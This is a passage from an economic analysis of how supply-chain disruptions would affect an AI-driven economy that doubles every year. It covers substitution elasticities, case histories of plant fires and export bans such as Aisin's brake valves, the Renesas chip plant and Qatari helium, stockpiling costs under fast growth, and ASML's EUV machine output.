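Part of the increase comes from differences between the estimates, which cover different countries, use different methods and divide inputs into categories of different sizes. Firms do get better at replacing one material with another over time, but even after years they can't easily use more workers and machines to make up for having fewer materials. The elasticity between materials as a whole and a firm's labour and capital is about 0.6 both after one year in Japan and after seven years in India.

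The rows for a few months show how much the lost output depends on the exact elasticity of substitution. Even at 0.62, which looks low, a manufacturer could lose nine-tenths of a small input with little effect on its output. At 0.2, the same loss would cut output by two-thirds.

### What this means for yearly doubling

Output at the Japanese carmakers' American plants fell by almost 60 per cent at the worst point and recovered within about six months, so the average loss was perhaps 30 per cent. If an economy doubling every year lost 30 per cent of its output for six months, it would lose a little under two months of reinvestment and end up about 10 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

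If the same loss lasted two years, it would do much more damage, leaving the economy about seven months behind and a third smaller than it would otherwise have been. German industry had two years to adjust to nearly static demand, but in an economy that kept doubling, a replacement that took two years to arrive would have to cover four times the original use.

After an accident, users have only the substitutes available at the time, so the estimates for a few months apply. If a supplier is growing too slowly, its customers can see the shortage coming and redesign their products in advance, so the one-year estimate is more relevant. In the earlier example of a 1 per cent input that falls behind, output after ten years was 42 per cent below its unrestricted path with an elasticity of 0.5. With the one-year estimate of 1.18, it would be only 3 per cent below, and the scarce input's share of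 costs would fall instead of rising.

These studies cannot show how much AI would shorten the adjustment, because none separates the time staff spent redesigning products and finding suppliers from the time spent building and testing.

### Inputs with no other maker

Moll and colleagues think the German experience holds lessons for a future break with China or a crisis over Taiwan, because market economies have "a tremendous ability to adapt". They are probably right about most goods. But Germany's adjustment relied heavily on other sellers of an identical product. Factories could switch from Russian to Norwegian gas without months of testing. If there had been no other sellers, Germany would have had to do without more than half its gas instead of a fifth. A chipmaker that lost ASML would have no other seller.

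Car parts are a closer comparison because their makers design them for particular customers. But supply resumed within months of the 2011 earthquake, so the episode doesn't show what Japanese-owned factories would have done if they had lost their suppliers permanently, or how long that would have taken.

The one-year elasticity of 1.18 is even harder to apply to a sole supplier. It is an average over everything that Japanese firms buy, and the value for a few of those inputs could still be near zero. Barrot and Sauvagnat's results show how much inputs can differ, since losing a supplier of standard goods did customers almost no harm. Their specialised suppliers were those in the more specialised half of the sample, and many of them must have had competitors. Losing a sole supplier would also affect all its customers worldwide at once, so none of them would have parts to spare to take over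 another's orders.

A permanent loss could prompt more substitution than the 2011 shortage did. A carmaker that expects its parts back in three months will usually wait, because a redesign would take longer than the shortage. If Zeiss's mirrors were gone for good, chipmakers and governments would pay for every alternative at once. China has made a similar effort under export controls, but lithography has remained a serious constraint. For an input that hard to copy, the near-zero elasticity measured over a few months could apply for years, until someone builds a second source or designs a chip that does not need it.

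## Case histories of plants that stopped

When an input has no substitute, buyers have to wait until somebody repairs the plant or starts making the product elsewhere. Company reports, trade news and academic case studies give dates for several plants that supplied a large part of an industry. In the table, "first output" is the number of days from the accident until regular production resumed, and "full output" is the number until production returned to its old level.

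| Plant | Share of supply lost | First output | Full output | What filled the gap | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Chemical, resin for chip packages, July 1993 | About 60% of world | At most 150 | Not published | Mainly stocks | Some memory prices doubled |
| Aisin, brake valves, February 1997 | Nearly all of Toyota's | 3, at another firm | 16 for Toyota, 58 for Aisin | About 70 other firms | Toyota lost output of 70,000 vehicles, then recouped most of it |
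| Renesas, car chips, March 2011 | 20% of world | 82 | About 200 (forecast) | Stocks, other fabs | Toyota's output in Japan 78% down in April, with many other parts also missing |
| Western Digital, disk drives, October 2011 | About 60% of the firm's capacity | 46 | 260 to 350 (forecast) | Little at first, later a new line in Malaysia | Quarterly shipments down 45% |
| Evonik, nylon-12 feedstock, March 2012 | No reliable figure | 245 to 275 | About 310 | Other nylons | Carmakers' suppliers had to change materials |
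| Renesas, fire, March 2021 | One of the site's two wafer lines | 29 | 97 | Other fabs | Shipments expected back after about 120 days |
| Spruce Pine, high-purity quartz, September 2024 | 70–90% of world | About 14 | Not published | Stocks | None reported |
| Novelis, aluminium sheet, September 2025 | About 40% of US carmakers' supply | 265 | Not published | Other Novelis mills, rival firms | Lost truck production at Ford and Stellantis |

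The share of supply lost explains little of the difference in recovery times. Spruce Pine, the source of most of the world's high-purity quartz, began producing again in about two weeks, while an aluminium mill with a much smaller share of its market took almost nine months. A plant can also resume production long before it returns to full capacity. Western Digital restarted one building after 46 days but expected to need at least another seven months to regain its old capacity.

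### Brake valves from seventy firms

Early on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire broke out at a plant in Kariya, Japan, owned by Aisin Seiki, one of Toyota's closest suppliers. Within five hours it had destroyed almost all the lines that made proportioning valves, which control the pressure on a car's rear brakes to help prevent skidding. The valve was about the size of a cigarette packet and cost at most 1,400 yen. Nearly every Toyota needed one, and Aisin made them only at this plant. Toyota had enough in stock for two or three days.

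In *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) reconstructed what happened next from interviews with managers at six of the firms involved. Aisin set up an emergency unit at 5:30 that morning, while the lines were still burning. By Sunday it was faxing its drawings to firms that might be able to make valves. Sixty-two agreed to try, and the number later reached about 70. They included Toyota, several brake makers and Brother, a sewing-machine manufacturer that had never made a car part. About 150 more firms helped indirectly, for instance by finding machine tools, some of which came from showrooms.

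The drawings left out details that a first-time maker needed. Aisin could give little advice because its know-how was in special-purpose machines that the fire had wrecked. The other firms had to use machining centres (general-purpose, computer-controlled machine tools) and work out how to program them. Aisin had salvaged only enough special drills to give each firm one, so operators worked slowly to avoid breaking it. There were over 100 main types of valve, and each valve had to pass at least 70 inspection steps.

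Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, finished a prototype valve on Monday and began volume production on Tuesday. Almost all of Toyota's plants were idle on Tuesday and Wednesday. Denso, a much larger supplier, started on Wednesday evening at 1,600 valves a day. Another supplier, Kayaba, passed its share of the work to three small workshops, one of which had six employees and made its own drills. All the valves went to Aisin for final assembly and checking.

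Toyota began to reopen its plants on Thursday, and all of them were running by the following Monday. A week later, they were making the planned 15,500 vehicles a day, although Aisin's own lines still supplied less than a tenth of the valves. It took Aisin until the end of March to make nearly all of them again. Toyota said it later made up most of the lost vehicles through overtime, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen.

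They attribute the speed mainly to skills that Toyota's suppliers had developed over years of solving production problems together. The suppliers also had strong reasons to help, since many were losing millions of yen each day that Toyota's production was stopped, and they started work without agreeing on payment. Toyota concluded that it could rely on this network. Matsuo (2015) reports in *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* that the company kept a single supplier for the valve because a second would have cost too much. When an earthquake in 2007 stopped Riken, which made more than half of Japan's specialised piston rings, Toyota again lost only about three days of production.

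### Repairing a chip plant with 2,500 helpers

The earthquake of March 2011 disrupted the same network's supply of a part that was harder to make, the microcontroller. A modern car contains about 50 of these small chips, which run functions such as fuel injection. Toyota bought its electronic control systems from several suppliers, partly to reduce its dependence on Denso. The earthquake revealed that all of these suppliers bought the same microcontrollers from one Renesas plant, at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. The plant made a fifth of the world's automotive microcontrollers.

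Matsuo, who had advised Renesas and one of its predecessors until 2010, describes collapsed walls and ceilings, and clean rooms that people could enter in street shoes. The earthquake had damaged hundreds of precision machines. On 21 March, Renesas expected to need six months to restart mass production. Wafers would take a further two months to pass through the plant, so customers faced a wait of about eight months for new chips.

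Carmakers, electronics firms, equipment makers and builders sent people to help Renesas repair its plant after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, at times more than 2,500 a day. They worked around the clock and ran many repairs in parallel. The site was hard to reach because trains had stopped and there was no petrol, a Renesas executive told Design News (*Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*, 2011). Renesas began test production on 23 April and mass production on 1 June, less than three months after the earthquake (Renesas, 2011).

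The helpers halved the repair time but could not shorten the two months each wafer spent in production. The total wait fell from about eight months to five. In an industrial explosion, robots could provide a similar workforce at any damaged plant.

Moving production elsewhere took longer than it had with brake valves. Renesas had inherited its fabs from three companies with different production methods, so even a fab with the same wafer size and fineness of pattern could not simply take over a product. Car-chip buyers also certify individual production lines and write software for a particular chip. A rival's chip might respond at a slightly different speed, which would force engineers to retune the controls for safety. In June, other Renesas fabs and outside manufacturers replaced only 10 per cent of the plant's old capacity, though Renesas expected them to reach 50 per cent by October.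 Renesas chose GlobalFoundries as a manufacturer partly because some Renesas engineers already knew one of GlobalFoundries' fabs, which had once belonged to Hitachi.

Stocks met much of the demand until the repaired lines could ship chips. Renesas told customers that finished chips and part-processed wafers would meet about 70 per cent of the orders due by the end of May, according to Evertiq, an electronics trade news service. Toyota's output in Japan was 54 per cent below the previous year's level in May, but only 16 per cent below it in June. The repaired lines did not ship their first chips until August, so Toyota must have recovered largely on chips from stock, salvaged wafers and other fabs. Matsuo attributes the three months Toyota took to recover to the microcontroller shortage, but Toyota was also short of about 150 different parts in April, so it is hard to say how much of the delay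 the chips caused.

### What shortened the stoppages

The explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's plant on 4 July 1993 shows how much modest stocks can help. The plant made about 60 per cent of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in packaging around 80 per cent of all chips. According to Tech Monitor, most users had enough resin for one or two months, and so did Sumitomo. With the other 40 per cent of supply still arriving, the users' stocks alone would have lasted between 1.7 and 3.3 months. If Sumitomo's stock equalled one or two months of its own sales, the combined stocks would have lasted between 2.7 and 5.3 months, provided that everyone shared. The plant was working again after about five months.

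Tech Monitor reported at the time that the price of a memory module had risen from $33 to between $65 and $72 within about a week, and that small computer makers suffered most because they held few chips. Prices rose more from fear of a shortage than from an actual one. By the end of November, the American chipmakers' trade association had announced that the restart would prevent a shortage, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

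Spruce Pine recovered quickly mainly because the equipment survived. Both quartz producers shut down before Hurricane Helene arrived. One, Sibelco, suffered only minor damage, kept its finished stock and mostly needed electricity, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*. All its employees were safe. The 70 to 90 per cent share of world supply in the table comes from a Particle.news summary and is only a rough guide.

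Western Digital's plant at Bang Pa-in in Thailand stood in about six feet of water from 15 October 2011. Workers had pumped the industrial estate dry by 17 November, restored the main power on 26 November and restarted production on 30 November, according to CDRinfo's *Western Digital Resumes Hard Drive Production in Thailand*. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that Thai navy divers had helped take apart submerged machines that make sliders, the parts that read and write data, so that engineers could refurbish them. There was still a severe shortage of drives, and TWICE (2012) reports that Western Digital shipped 28.5 million in a quarter, against 52.2 million a year earlier.

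Minor damage can stop a whole chip plant. The March 2021 fire at Renesas' Naka plant burned about 5 per cent of one clean-room floor and 2 per cent of the building's manufacturing equipment (Renesas, *UPDATE 3*, 2021). Wafers moved between that floor and the undamaged one above, so neither could work without the other. A later count found 23 affected machines. By mid-April, equipment makers had promised 17 replacements within the month (Renesas, *UPDATE 6*, 2021). Production restarted after 29 days but did not return to its previous level until 24 June (Renesas, *UPDATE 10*, 2021), more than three weeks later than Renesas had planned in April.

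Spare capacity was harder to find in 2021 because chips were scarce everywhere. Renesas could in principle make about two-thirds of the affected products at its other fabs or at outside manufacturers, but demand had already filled much of that capacity. Within a month it had found enough capacity to cover nearly all of those products. An industry doubling every year would face this problem permanently, since its suppliers would be running at full capacity and its buyers would use each delivery as soon as it came.

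On 31 March 2012, a fire at Evonik's plant in Marl, Germany, killed two employees and stopped the production of CDT, a starting material for nylon 12, which carmakers use in tubing. Evonik made up for the loss mainly by offering other materials. *Fire at the CDT plant* (2012) says that within a month the company was offering customers four other types of nylon that needed no CDT. Rebuilding began in June and took six months. The plant started up in December and passed a three-day test at full capacity in early February, according to *Evonik producing CDT and polyamide 12 without any limitations* (2013). Evonik already knew how to make CDT and had customers waiting, so its first output eight months after the fire is a useful guide to how long it takes to replace a destroyed chemical plant quickly. The company later considered building a second CDT plant, British Plastics and Rubber reported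 in *Evonik would consider a second CDT plant* (2013).

Repairs can also go wrong. A fire in September 2025 stopped the hot mill at Novelis's aluminium plant in Oswego, New York, which reportedly supplies about 40 per cent of the aluminium sheet that US carmakers use, according to American Machinist's *Novelis Aluminum Mill to Restart Sooner*. Repair crews worked day and night, and by early November Novelis had obtained all of the nearly 7,000 parts it needed (Novelis, 2026). It expected to restart the mill by the end of December, but on 20 November another serious fire broke out where crews were repairing the damage from the first. The mill did not restart until 8 June 2026, according to S&P Global's *Novelis restarts Oswego hot mill after fires disrupted aluminum supply to Ford* (2026).

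After the fire, Novelis brought in aluminum from its other mills and from competitors, but not enough to prevent losses. Stellantis stopped a truck plant for at least three weeks, according to S&P Global's *Stellantis' Michigan plant halts production due to aluminum shortage*. Ford responded by planning to build 50,000 extra trucks in 2026, as Argus reported in *Ford boosts trucks on demand, Novelis fire* (2025).

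### A fire at an EUV mirror plant

Few of these advantages would help if a fire destroyed the plant where Zeiss makes mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. Fabs could keep using their installed machines, but ASML could finish new ones only with the mirrors that it and Zeiss already had ready or nearly ready.

ASML, its customers and several governments would send as many people and as much money as Zeiss could use, and AI could plan the work and search for ways to speed it up. If the building were damaged but most of the equipment survived, the best comparison would be Renesas in 2011. Zeiss would need about three months for repairs, and then the time it takes to make a mirror.

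Zeiss would probably take longer than Renesas did to replace lost equipment. Chip equipment makers sell similar machines to many fabs, so they could deliver most of what Renesas needed within weeks. Machines that polish or measure EUV mirrors have hardly any other users, so their makers may have to build replacements to order. Zeiss may have designed some of these machines itself.

If EUV mirror production stopped, drawings would help other firms much less than they helped the firms that made valves for Aisin. Those firms had machining centres and experience of precise metalwork, and they still struggled with a valve that cost a few dollars. No other firm makes EUV mirrors to ASML's standard, so none could step in as Koritsu Sangyo did. ASML's policy of keeping a second firm competent in a part could help with some components, but a firm with some of the skills would still lack the plant.

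Evonik's eight months therefore looks like an optimistic estimate of the time needed to rebuild a destroyed mirror plant, even if its staff survived. If no new fab could open during those eight months, and the rest of the economy could not grow without new fabs, an economy that would otherwise have doubled every year would end up about 37 per cent smaller than on its original path. This overstates the harm of an eight-month stoppage, since machines already delivered would still go into new fabs. On the other hand, after eight months of yearly doubling, a plant rebuilt at its old size could meet only about 63 per cent of the demand that customers had originally planned for.

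### Small fires and the missing disaster

The plants in the table are well documented because their stoppages alarmed their customers. Less serious accidents are common. In August 2026, a roof fire at a fab run by Vanguard, a Taiwanese chipmaker, caused no major disruption, according to Chen (2026), in *Vanguard says Taoyuan fab fire did not disrupt production*. Two months later, a fire hit one of the five sites of Episil-Precision, which prepares wafers for chipmakers. Huang (2026), in *Episil-Precision fire hits under 10% of capacity*, reported that the company expected to restart the affected lines within two weeks.

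In February 2021, a month before the fire, an earthquake also shut the Naka plant for checks. Evertiq's *Renesas Naka facility is back to full operation* reports that Renesas had it back at full capacity eight days later. A list of every accident at an important plant would therefore give a much shorter typical recovery time than the table does. It would also include stoppages whose effects are still unclear, such as the fire on 4 November 2026 that killed two workers at a Panasonic plant in Taiwan. The plant makes laminates for fast circuit boards, including those in AI servers, and the fire could affect about 4 per cent of the world's supply of high-end laminate, according to Evertiq's *Two dead after Panasonic CCL plant fire* (2026).

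Selection also leaves out the opposite kind of case. No plant in the table was the world's only source of its product. Sumitomo's competitors still made 40 per cent of the resin, and Aisin's valve was single-sourced only for Toyota. None of these accidents killed everyone who knew how to run the plant. Two Evonik employees died, but the company could still rebuild its process, and Aisin's engineers were available to check every valve that other firms made.

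In the worst accident, the chip supply chain would lose the only plant making a product, its special machines, and most of its experienced staff. Nobody knows how long recovery would take. Such an accident is presumably much less likely than an ordinary fire, and a firm with several sites or good records would reduce the danger further. Helpers like those who rescued Renesas would have nobody to explain the process to them, so recovery would depend on how quickly they could learn to make the product again.

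## Case histories of cut trade routes and export bans

An undamaged plant is useless to its customers if its product cannot reach them. Wars, export bans and unsafe sea lanes have caused several such stoppages since 2019. Engineers can estimate how long a repair will take, but the length of these stoppages depends on governments and armies, so buyers don't know how long their stocks have to last.

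### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Fabs blow helium across the back of each wafer during etching to carry heat away, and no other gas does this at an acceptable cost. Producers separate helium from natural gas, so a plant that stops processing gas also stops making helium. *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports that Qatar produced 63 million cubic metres in 2025, a third of the world's supply. All of it came from the Ras Laffan complex, and ships from there must pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

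The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian drones hit Ras Laffan on 2 March, and Qatar's state gas company halted production. Two days later it declared force majeure, which freed it from its delivery contracts. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reported that, after more strikes on 18 and 19 March, the company expected a lasting 14 per cent cut in its helium exports. An analyst quoted by MEXC said the rest of the complex was idle because Qatar was waiting for the Strait of Hormuz to reopen.

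An insulated container keeps helium liquid for 35 to 48 days, after which the helium warms up and escapes through the valves. In 2026, about 200 of these containers, each costing around $1 million, were stuck in the Middle East, and buyers who found helium elsewhere still needed containers to transport it. When Qatar's neighbours blockaded the country in June 2017, its helium plants stopped for almost three weeks and the market lost about 120 container loads, Peak Scientific reported. At that rate, 200 containers could carry about five weeks of Qatari output.

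Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, estimated in March that other sources could replace only about half of the loss. He counted 600 to 700 million cubic feet from a new Russian plant, roughly 300 million from a storage site in Germany, and some more from American caverns (The National, 2026). The Russian and German sources would cover 40 to 45 per cent of Qatar's yearly output of about 2,200 million cubic feet. But Russia restricted its exports in April to protect its own supply, and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026).

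The large chipmakers kept producing despite the Middle East helium supply shock. In March, Tom's Hardware had described the chip supply chain as being on a "two-week clock". By late June, TSMC expected no significant impact, and Infineon and STMicroelectronics reported none, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had started the year with enough helium to last until at least June and were paying extra for American supplies. Fabs had also improved their helium recycling since the pandemic. Underground caverns, which can store helium far longer than containers can, held more than the chip industry uses in a year.

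The main reason was that chipmakers could outbid almost everyone else. Petroni and Orru's article puts their share of the world's helium use at about a quarter, while *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026) puts it at 10 to 15 per cent. Even at the higher figure, and with no Qatari helium at all, the remaining supply was more than two and a half times what chipmakers needed. The shortage fell on other users. Most of this evidence is statements by companies, which like to reassure their customers, but a big cut in chip output would have been hard to hide during an AI boom.

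Fast growth would soon end that advantage. If chipmakers' helium use started at a quarter of the old world supply and doubled every year, while supply stayed a third below its old level, they would need all of it after about 17 months and could then only bid against one another.

### The state of supply in late 2026

The Strait of Hormuz reopened and closed several times. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June, but the Revolutionary Guards declared the strait shut again on 20 June, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). GAPP's *QatarEnergy confirms explosion during Ras Laffan restart* reported that an explosion then interrupted QatarEnergy's restart at Ras Laffan. In August, trackers saw no tankers carrying Qatari liquefied natural gas (LNG) pass through the strait.

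Traffic partly recovered in the autumn. Between 1 and 25 November, 36 LNG tankers docked at Ras Laffan, 29 of them with their tracking signals off, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Qatari LNG Exports Set for Busiest Month Despited Increase in Insurance Costs* (2026). Exports were still only about 40 per cent of their pre-war level, though gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) gives a higher figure. War-risk insurance had risen from about 0.25 per cent of a ship's value to as much as 5 per cent, but shipowners evidently thought the voyages were worth the added cost, which could reach $12.5 million for a modern tanker.

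Helium production had partly resumed too. In October, 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026) reported that the spot price had tripled since the start of the war, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet. Most buyers paid less, because spot sales normally make up only about 2 per cent of the market. One supplier had restricted deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, but a chemist who follows the market told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Nine months of disruption to a third of the world's supply had apparently raised the chip industry's costs but reduced its output very little. Repairs to the damaged part of Ras Laffan could take three to five years.

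The closure of the strait also threatened the supply of naphtha, a light oil product that Asian chemical plants turn into plastics and solvents, including some that photoresist makers need. Naphtha is further up the supply chain than helium, and chipmaking uses a tiny share of it, so resist makers should be able to outbid the makers of ordinary plastics. But a chemical plant could shut down because its large customers cannot pay, which would also stop its production of a small, specialised product.

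### Neon, photoresist and metals

Earlier disruptions had already pushed chipmakers towards larger stocks and more suppliers. The table gives the share of supply at risk and the production customers lost in each case.

| Disruption | Supply affected | Duration | Lost production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese controls on South Korea, 2019 | About 90% of Korea's photoresist imports and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride | First licences after about a month; controls lifted in 2023 | None known at chipmakers |
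| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | One of the two main plants never reopened | None known at chipmakers |
| Chinese gallium, from 2023 | About 98% of the world's primary gallium | Exports near zero for about two months, then lower | No large stoppage known |
| Chinese rare-earth magnets, 2025 | Exports 74% down in May | About four months | Short stoppages at car plants |
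| Nexperia's Chinese plant, 2025 | About 70% of the firm's chips | About five weeks of a near-total ban | Honda cut output in North America |

Reuters calculated in March 2022, from company figures and Techcet data, that two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified 45 to 54 per cent of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers had stocks, and the makers of DUV lasers had reduced their machines' neon use after a price spike in 2014 and 2015. Steelworks can collect crude neon from the air they process, so new suppliers could start quickly. SK Hynix worked with the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC, and by October 2022 it was getting 40 per cent of its neon from within South Korea.

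Japan's controls on South Korea covered more specialised materials. From 4 July 2019, Japanese firms needed a separate licence for each shipment of certain photoresists, hydrogen fluoride (used for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August. Korean firms such as Soulbrain increased production, and the value of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell by about 86 per cent between 2018 and 2020. Samsung reportedly obtained photoresist for its EUV machines from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese firm JSR.

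Photoresist was much harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride. Most of it still came from Japan two years later, and the Belgian supplier relied on Japanese know-how. Japan approved its first photoresist shipment in early August, about a month after the controls began, so the case provides little evidence of what Korean fabs would have done without Japanese resist for a year.

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for about a year. Gallium is used in power and radio chips. Other countries could extract it from the ore that aluminium producers already process, but they had mostly stopped because Chinese gallium was cheaper. Buyers used stocks, recycled scrap and paid prices well above those inside China. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024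 that a complete ban on both metals would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, about 0.01 per cent. That estimate assumes the economy can adjust its spending, and a single firm without gallium could fare much worse.

China's controls on rare earths did more immediate damage because they also covered finished magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets. Its magnet exports in May were 74 per cent lower than a year earlier, and Ford and Suzuki briefly stopped making some models. By August, exports were again above the previous year's level. Elon Musk said in April that the controls were also affecting Tesla's humanoid robots, whose arms need such magnets. An economy that doubled its stock of robots every year would depend on magnets as well as chips.

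### Cheap parts that stopped car plants

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, makes diodes and transistors that often cost a few cents each. It produced many of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 per cent of its chips in Dongguan, China. The Dutch government took control of important company decisions on 30 September 2025, citing fears that the owner was moving technology and production abroad. China blocked exports from the Dongguan plant on 4 October.

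Honda stopped a factory in Mexico on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. Other firms made chips similar to Nexperia's, but carmakers had to check that a replacement worked in each electronic unit, and many did not know which of their suppliers' parts contained Nexperia chips. China began to grant exemptions in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the European side of the company had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese side's plant in Dongguan in late October, and the dispute between them continued into 2026.

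Carmakers lost more production from a few weeks without a part worth cents than chipmakers lost from nine months without much of the world's helium. Purified helium is the same whether it comes from Texas or Qatar, so a chipmaker can switch sources by paying more, but a carmaker cannot use a different transistor until engineers have tested it. The study of American disasters found the same pattern. Standard materials can still become chokepoints when there are too few containers or purification plants, but those are easier to add than a new maker of a specialised part.

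### Longer voyages

Ships can usually get round a blocked route if there is another sea lane. In late 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in the Red Sea, and most large container lines started sailing round Africa instead of using the Suez Canal. Trade through the canal in the first two months of 2024 was about half its level a year earlier, according to the International Monetary Fund. The detour added about ten days to the voyage between Asia and Europe. Tesla halted most production at its plant near Berlin from 29 January to 11 February because parts arrived late, but deliveries became regular again once the ships settled into the new schedule.

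The lasting effect on a fast-growing economy would be small. If every new machine took ten days longer to reach its factory, an economy that would otherwise double in a year would take about a week longer to do so, by the equation given earlier for a recurring wait. Finished chips would be delayed even less because firms usually send them by air. The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz did more harm because Qatar has no other sea route for its gas.

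### A blockade of Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would both close a trade route and cut off specialised products, above all TSMC's AI processors. Nobody has blockaded a supplier of comparable importance, so the available figures come from scenarios.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) that a blockade halting all of Taiwan's trade with the rest of the world would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. This includes up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue that companies using Taiwanese chips could lose. The estimate is biased downward because it leaves out sanctions, military action and most knock-on effects. It also has an upward bias, since it counts revenue at risk rather than lost GDP and makes little allowance for firms finding other chips or changing their products.

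Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would lower world output by about 5 per cent in the first year, and that a war that drew in the United States would lower it by about 10 per cent, or $10 trillion. It assumed that nothing could replace Taiwan's advanced chips, so production of phones and laptops would stall without them. It also included the effects of trade barriers and falling financial markets, which are partly guesses about how governments and investors would behave. The estimate doesn't separate these effects clearly enough to show how much of the 5 per cent comes from chips.

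Both estimates describe one year's losses in a slow-growing economy. In an industrial explosion, the delay to new computing capacity would matter more. AI processors already in data centres abroad would keep running, but if Taiwan still made nearly all new ones and the rest of the economy needed processors in a fixed proportion, a year's blockade would prevent about one doubling of the economy. The fabs might also stop before they ran out of buyers, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and requires gas importers to store only 11 days' supply.

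### Stocks and shipments in an economy that doubles every year

Larger stocks protect against all these disruptions, but they cost more when use grows fast, because the stock must grow too. A firm whose use grows at a continuous rate g must buy e^(gT) times what it uses each year to keep enough stock for T years without deliveries.

| Cover the firm wants | Extra purchases if use grows 3% a year | Extra purchases if use doubles every year |
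|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7% | 19% |
| 6 months | 1.5% | 41% |
| 1 year | 3% | 100% |
| 2 years | 6% | 300% |

For cheap materials, even the stockpiles in the last column are affordable. Packaging film makes up less than 0.2 per cent of the value of AI chips, so permanently keeping a year's supply in stock would cost less than another 0.2 per cent of that value. High-bandwidth memory is far more expensive, and a firm that stored a year's supply would have to leave half of every delivery in a warehouse while its competitors used theirs. If the supplier is already at full capacity, buyers can't order extra, so any stockpile would reduce current growth. A rapidly growing economy would therefore have good reason to store plenty of helium and film but very few processors or lithography machines.

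Fast growth makes it easier to spread production across several places. An economy that doubles every year builds as much capacity in that year as it already has, so it could put half of its plants somewhere new within a year. However, new plants usually do best near experienced staff and existing suppliers. Robots and AI would weaken this reason to build near existing plants if skills could be copied along with the software. Shorter supply lines would also save some of the time goods spend in transit.

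The helium market suggests that firms don't always take such precautions. The 2017 blockade showed how easily Qatari supplies could stop, yet Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports rose from 46 per cent to nearly 88 per cent in the four years to 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). The US government completed the sale of its helium reserve system in 2024, two years before it added helium to its list of critical materials (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Asian chipmakers have since switched to American helium, which has created a new dependence on one country (Wang, 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*).

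South Korea kept making more of its own hydrogen fluoride after 2019, with government support. But a firm that holds spare stocks or a second plant pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and their customers. When growth is fast, the firm also gives up the output it could have produced by using all its stocks and capacity immediately. Without pressure from governments or large buyers, firms will most likely hold ample stocks of cheap materials but make the specialised parts that are hardest to replace in a few plants, with little spare stock or capacity.

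## Production records from the AI boom

A supplier with no spare capacity can still expand when demand rises, and demand from AI companies has been high since 2023. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, put that year's capital spending across the AI supply chain at about a trillion dollars. The price of a lithography machine hardly matters to customers spending on this scale. Production figures from the boom are therefore a good guide to how fast a sole supplier grows when money is plentiful but its factories still depend on human staff.

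### ASML's output and plans

ASML sold 31 EUV machines in 2020, 42 in 2021, 40 in 2022, 53 in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to its annual reports. ASML counts a machine in the year it books the revenue, so a single year's figure can mislead, but sales clearly did not take off in the first years of the boom. The industry had once expected more. Goldman Sachs' *EUV made semiconductor chips will enable next wave of AI* mentions a prospect of over 80 machines a year by 2025.

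Production grew in 2026. In April, ASML (2026) expected to ship at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and said it could ship at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) had raised the 2026 figure to about 65. It planned to increase its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was investigating a further 30 per cent increase for 2028.

| Machines a year, as of July 2026 | 2026 | 2027 (planned) | 2028 (under study) |
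|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA EUV | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 |
| Immersion DUV | about 130 | about 170 | about 220 |

The 30 per cent figure covers only these two product lines. NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. Low-NA machines are the EUV machines that fabs use in volume today, and the newer high-NA machines print finer patterns. Immersion DUV machines, the most advanced of the older type, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer.

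In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to expand capacity beyond the second 30 per cent increase, set for 2028, and some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. It had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

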